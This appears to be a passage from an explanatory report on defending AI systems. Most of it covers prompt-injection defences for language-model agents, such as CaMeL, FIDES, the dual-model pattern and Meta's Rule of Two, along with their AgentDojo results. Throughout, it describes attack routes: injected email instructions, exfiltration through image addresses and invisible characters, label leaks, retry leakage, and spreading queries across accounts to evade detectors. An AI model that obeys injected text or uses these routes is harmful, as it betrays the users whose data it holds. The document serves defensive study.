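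Even an independent monitor can warn too late. When the Camry's collision warning sounded, it did so an average of 0.46 seconds before impact. At 28 mph, the car travels less than 6 metres in that time, but needs about 10 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. If a fallback had fully applied the brakes as soon as the warning sounded, the car would still have hit the obstacle at about 18 mph. A useful monitor has to react earlier, on weaker evidence, and will therefore be wrong more often.

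Even a tiny error rate matters when a monitor checks continuously. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With one false alarm per 10,000 checks, it would interrupt the journey between three and four times an hour. With one per million, it would interrupt the journey about once every 28 hours. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many false alarms but delay the response by another 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 28 mph travels 2.5 metres.

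An attacker may also want the system to stop. If a projected image of a pedestrian makes a car brake sharply on a fast road, that is dangerous even if every component works as intended. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback that is safe even when an attacker triggers it, which may mean slowing gradually or moving to the side of the road.

### New costs and new targets

Attackers can also trigger the defences of online systems. If a service locks an account after several suspicious inputs, someone else may be able to lock out its owner on purpose. A detector like Blacklight, which compares queries across all accounts, might reject an honest upload because another person has already sent the same picture. An attacker could exploit this by submitting popular images in advance. Keeping separate records for each account avoids that problem, but again lets attackers escape detection by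 spreading their queries across several accounts. Feng and colleagues defeated the 2019 detector this way with 2 to 21 accounts on average, depending on the attack.

Wrongly blocked actions by honest users also add up across layers. Three layers that each wrongly stop 1% of honest actions will together stop about 3% if their errors are independent. Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers instead of blocking them reduces the harm to users but takes staff time. If a platform receives a million uploads a day and refers 0.9% of them for review, its staff must check 9,000, which takes 150 hours a day at one minute each. An attacker can lengthen the queue by sending suspicious but harmless material.

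Separate components make repairs easier. Evtimov and colleagues found that replacing a classifier could take a long time, because other software expected its outputs in a particular pattern. Some systems had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. The team therefore preferred to leave the classifier unchanged and put separate checks in front of it, which engineers could update as soon as they discovered an attack. But many of these checks are themselves machine-learning models. Evtimov and colleagues found them less robust than the classifiers they protected, partly because there was less data to train them on. They expected adversarial examples to fool these checks too.

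## Limiting what a deceived language-model agent can do

Account bans and query limits offer little protection against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the service that runs the agent and may need to send only one email. Designers have therefore looked for ways to limit what an agent can do after it has read malicious text.

### Why an agent can't reliably separate instructions from data

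*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the loop in which an agent works. The software sends the model the whole conversation, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything again. Each message has a tag that shows where it came from, but the software joins all the messages into one string of text before the model processes them.

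A sentence such as "Please forward the contract to our lawyers" is an instruction if the user typed it, but only information if it comes from an email the agent is summarising. The tags help the model distinguish the two cases, and training makes it more likely to respect them, but nothing outside the model enforces the distinction.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Language models have no separate channel for data. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary".

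Training models to resist attacks and adding filters both lower the success rate of attacks, but adaptive attackers have defeated most of the published defences of these kinds that they tried. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which more limited agents would still be useful.

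### Two models and a controller

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed an early design that follows this rule. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divides the assistant into three parts:

- *A privileged model* receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text.
- *A quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools.
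- *A controller*, which is ordinary software, carries out actions and passes material between the models.

If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as $VAR2, and the privileged model sends a command to display $VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email can reach only the quarantined model, which can't act on it.

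Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The assistant's output can also leak data without any tool call. If the output includes an image from an attacker's server, the image's address can contain private text, which the server receives when the user's software requests the image. A safe design therefore has to restrict links and images as well as tools.

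### One request through CaMeL

The two-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind design that addresses this gap, called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Willison reproduces the paper's main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes.

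The privileged model, which acts as a planner, sees only this request. It writes a program in a restricted version of the language Python. In simplified form, the program is:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(document, recipient=address)
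```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to list an address the attacker controls as Bob's. The quarantined model returns that address, and under the 2023 pattern the controller would send the document there, even though the planner had chosen the right steps.

CaMeL prevents this by attaching a label to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that the label records which sources a value came from and who may read it. When the interpreter computes one value from another, it carries the label over, so the address's label traces it to the meeting notes. Before sending the email, the interpreter gives the requested action, its inputs and their labels to a policy, a short piece of code that returns "allow" or "deny". In Willison's explanation, the policy for sending email requires a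 trusted recipient. The attacker's address isn't trusted, so the system asks the user before sending anything.

The label records where the address came from but not whether it is correct. Bob's real address would have the same label if the assistant had found it in the same notes, so the user might have to approve that too. A policy that accepts anyone in the user's contacts would avoid this unnecessary approval request and still stop the attacker.

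The document's name also comes from the notes, so the attacker could make the assistant send Bob the wrong file. The policy can stop this only if the file's label shows that Bob isn't allowed to read it.

A conventional sandbox, which restricts what a program can access, gives less protection than CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email. CaMeL's policy can depend on whose data the email contains and where the address came from.

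### FIDES and the labels it combines

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before the assistant reads any data. FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, keeps the ordinary loop, in which the planner chooses each step after the previous one has run. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still see trusted data, which makes planning easier.

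Each value has two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a value computed from several others is untrusted if any of them is. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the value. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

FIDES checks two basic policies before a tool call. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if it depends entirely on trusted data. The other policy allows information to go only to people on that information's list of permitted readers, so the agent could send the combined text to B but not to A. Designers can relax the integrity policy for part of an action, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing its text to come from a web search.

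Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent can do this in five steps:

1. Fetch the emails and store them in a variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and accept only "yes" or "no".
3. Show that answer to the planner.
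4. If it is "yes", have the quarantined model extract the details into another variable.
5. Create the event from that variable without showing its contents to the planner.

The planner learns one bit of information from the emails. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy can allow the event. This argument is good when the attacker needs to convey a command, but if the question is whether to approve a payment, one wrong bit is all the attacker needs. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests, so the results below don't measure how well it works.

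### Six patterns for more limited agents

Many agents have a narrow purpose and don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns and apply them to ten example applications. Two of the patterns are the dual-model design and the code-writing approach used in CaMeL.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker's text reaches the request |
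| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what those calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Corrupt the text that the quarantined model returns |
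| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that processes the untrusted data | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before it writes the reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

Map-reduce suits an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included but can't use it to make the agent send any other file, so the attack achieves no more than submitting a fake invoice would.

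A fixed plan can give much less protection than it seems to if its tools are powerful. For example, suppose an assistant that organises files has committed to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The designer has to restrict the commands' inputs as well as the choice of commands.

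### What the designs cost on AgentDojo

Most of these designs report results on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, each combining a task with an attack. Later versions contain over 900 combinations. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and Slack. A user might ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to send calendar entries to an outside server. After each run, ordinary code checks whether actions such as sending an email or transferring money took place, so the score doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

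Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

The tool filter disables every tool the model doesn't predict it will need. The Sanitizer, designed by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, uses another language model to remove suspicious text from tool results before the agent reads them. CaMeL reduced task completion by 29 percentage points when there was no attack, but under attack, an agent using CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the unprotected agent. These figures come from CaMeL's designers, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them.

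*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduced CaMeL, reports that it also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent without it. Tokens are the pieces of text that model providers charge for, so a request that normally costs ten cents would cost about 28 cents.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL, rerun with the published code, stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Its designers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

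CaMeL's planner has to write code to process a tool's output before it has seen any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed descriptions of every tool's output format to complete a reasonable number of tasks, and AgentDojo doesn't supply them by default. A developer can write these descriptions with modest effort, once for each set of tools, but comparisons that leave them out understate how well CaMeL performs.

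Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent, each with and without policy checks. The completion rates below were measured using GPT-4o with no attack and averaged over the four settings. The attack counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but the researchers judged were not.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 84.3% | 152 |
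| Ordinary agent with checks | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 50.0% | 0 |

The policy checks stop the attacks but make the agent less useful, and FIDES recovers some of that usefulness. It completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks, the result emphasised in the paper's summary, but 34 percentage points fewer than the unprotected agent. The 6.3% loss also given in the summary is for a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, with the checks switched off. FIDES works better with stronger models. With the checks on, it completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

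Two choices in the experiment favour FIDES's security score. First, its designers marked as untrusted every type of data that AgentDojo's attacks use, so the labels fitted the attacks exactly, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. Second, Costa and colleagues excluded three attacks against FIDES with checks that AgentDojo had counted as successful. Across their tests, the software had blocked the action in some of the excluded cases. In others, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only the text the user received. Excluding these cases is reasonable in a test of whether the policies work, but some of the attacks could still mislead a user.

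FIDES's designers give no token counts but expect the extra calls to its quarantined model to increase costs and delays. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need especially long plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL cost $5.40 on 17 desktop tasks with up to five attempts each, or about 32 cents a task. The planner produced roughly three times as much output as the models that read the screen, because it had to write instructions for many possible situations in advance. Adding a consistency check raised the total to $11.57.

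A perfect score on AgentDojo is becoming less informative as models improve. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that no attacks in a selection of existing test cases succeeded with any defence. On newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. With CaMeL, 2.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 27.5% of tasks. With the filter PromptArmor, 7.5% succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL allowed one successful attack and PromptArmor allowed three, which could easily be chance, but the difference in tasks completed is far too large to be chance.

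### What the guarantee covers

The case for these designs rests mainly on how they work, since no benchmark can include every attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally states the guarantee for the two-model pattern by comparing a run that contains an injection with one that doesn't. Both runs follow the same plan and can differ only in the quarantined model's answers. An injection can therefore make an answer wrong but can't add a tool call. If the plan contains a conditional, a wrong answer may change which branch runs, but the planner wrote both branches from the user's request.

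Labels also guarantee that data is used only as the policy allows, provided that the labels are correct and the software applies them properly. For example, if the policy requires a trusted recipient, the agent can't send an email to an untrusted address. Without labels, the quarantined model could copy private notes into a reply that the plan already included.

Several kinds of harm remain possible even when the software works as intended.

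An attacker can make a summary false by sending an email that instructs the quarantined model to leave out a warning or return an empty summary, and the assistant will display the result. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trusted inputs as well as trusted actions, but that would rule out most summaries of incoming email.

Permitted actions can contain harmful data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a reply to an attacker's email. An injection could make the assistant search for sensitive information and hide it in the reply as invisible characters. The user would see an ordinary message to the right person. Labels can prevent this only if the policy forbids that person from receiving the hidden information.

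Policies can be too weak. For example, a company might let its assistant email colleagues without approval because the information stays inside the company. An attacker could then make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. CaMeL's designers also acknowledge the burden of writing policies and updating them as tools and staff change.

Users can approve an attack by mistake. Willison warned in 2023 that people who receive constant requests would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. At 20 requests each working day, a user would see about 5,000 a year, perhaps only one of them malicious. An approval step works best when the policy can settle nearly every ordinary case without the user's approval.

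The guarantee also assumes that the user's own request is safe. If a user copies a malicious instruction from a website into the chat, the planner will treat it as the user's request.

### Gaps in the labels

CaMeL's labels can also fail. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that a program can leak a secret through a step it skips. In a simplified version, the program starts with a public value, "the balance is high", and changes it only if the secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the value, so CaMeL doesn't update the value's label. The value is still labelled public although it now reveals that the balance is high, and the program can use it to decide whether to send an email.

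The code around the interpreter also leaks information, because it retries programs that a policy has blocked. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on the secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. One bit does little harm, but unlimited retries can reveal the whole secret. For example, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a six-digit code, which has a million possible values, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

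These are flaws in the guarantee, but an attacker would struggle to exploit them. The planner has to write the leaking program, and it doesn't see the attacker's text. So the attacker would need to influence the user's request, or find a request for which the planner happens to write such a program.

FIDES allows leaks of this kind by design. It restricts the direct movement of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues argue that a stricter rule would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret.

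Garby and colleagues built an agent and used proof-checking software to prove that it tracks labels correctly. It completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. The new agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The researchers have shown that an agent's label tracking can be proved correct without making the agent less useful, at least in one of the benchmark's four settings.

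### Official advice and deployed agents

In December 2025, the NCSC advised developers to plan for successful prompt injections. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports its warning that the weakness may never be fully mitigated, so defenders should focus on reducing its impact. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* adds that developers should treat models as "confusable deputies". The phrase adapts a security term for a program that is tricked into misusing its authority by someone with fewer privileges.

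Meta had published a simple design rule in October. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces it. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside world.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, has access to the user's inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties the rule restricts. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports that such an agent should work under supervision, for example with human approval. Many useful assistants would therefore still need approval requests, which cause fatigue.

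The rule is easy to apply, but it is coarser than CaMeL's labels. An accompanying diagram marks every combination of two properties as "Safe", which goes too far, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files may do serious damage without access to any private data. Meta words its own claim more carefully, promising only to avoid the "highest impact" consequences.

Google combines hard limits with model-based checks in the agent it is building into its Chrome browser. Google describes prompt injection as an open challenge and aims to make attacks "difficult and costly". The design has three main layers:

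- *A critic model* judges whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. 9to5Google reports that it sees only a description of the action, so a web page can't address it directly. If it rejects an action, the planner must try again, and repeated failures return control to the user.
- *Limits on websites* restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task. TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025) explains that the agent may only read some of these sites, while on others it may also act.
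- *User confirmations* are a further safeguard, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Like Willison's privileged model, the critic doesn't receive untrusted text directly. But it is still a language model making a judgement, and an injected action may look as if it serves the user. For example, an agent told to buy shoes could buy them from the wrong seller. The limits on websites give firmer protection against data theft, because the agent can't send anything to a site outside the permitted set.

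### The case for trained resistance and monitoring

The main argument for relying on trained models, filters and monitoring is that they leave agents more useful. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, the Sanitizer and CaMeL both stopped every attack, but agents completed 20 percentage points more tasks with the Sanitizer, which also needs no policies or labels.

System-level limits can fail where an agent's actions have no clear structure. *INFUSE* (2026) tested defences on a coding agent that writes free-form commands for the operating system. Controls modelled on CaMeL left the attack success rate about the same. A strict list of permitted commands cut completed tasks by 64 to 75% on three of the four models with usable figures. Of the defences added in this test, only the one that changed the model measurably improved security. The researchers caution that they had to adapt both system-level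 designs to this agent, so the result may not apply to other versions.

CaMeL's zero is stronger evidence than the Sanitizer's because it follows from rules that apply however an attack is worded, within the limits of CaMeL's guarantee. The Sanitizer is a language model that reads the attacker's text, and its score shows only that it resisted the attacks in the test. Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves describe the benchmark's attacks as weak and call for adaptive ones.

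How much this matters depends on what is at stake. If v is the value of a completed task and c the cost of a successful attack, the average net value of a task is

u × v − q × s × c,

where u is the share of tasks the agent completes, q the share of tasks that contain an attack, and s the attack success rate. With the results from *The Devil is in the Context*, PromptArmor has u = 0.90 and s = 0.075, and CaMeL has u = 0.275 and s = 0.025. The two are equally good when

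0.625 × v = 0.05 × q × c.

If one task in 1,000 contains an attack and a completed task is worth $1, CaMeL is the better choice only when a successful attack costs more than $12,500. If attackers adapted to the filter and raised its failure rate to 90%, as the adaptive attacks described earlier did against most defences, the threshold would fall to about $710. These amounts are rough because the completion rates come from a small test, but they show that a filter can be a sensible choice for an agent that summarises news and a poor one for an agent that can transfer a company's money.

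The loss of usefulness also varies with the task. With GPT-4o, FIDES with checks lowered the completion rate, relative to the unprotected agent, by 16 percentage points on workspace tasks but by about 46 points in banking and Slack. Costa and colleagues' classification of the tasks helps to explain the difference, since only 5% of the workspace tasks require the planner to see untrusted data before choosing its next step, compared with over 40% in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A coding agent that follows a README file to install software has the same problem. An email and calendar assistant loses much less usefulness under strict limits, and its designer can still use a trained model within them to make false summaries less likely.
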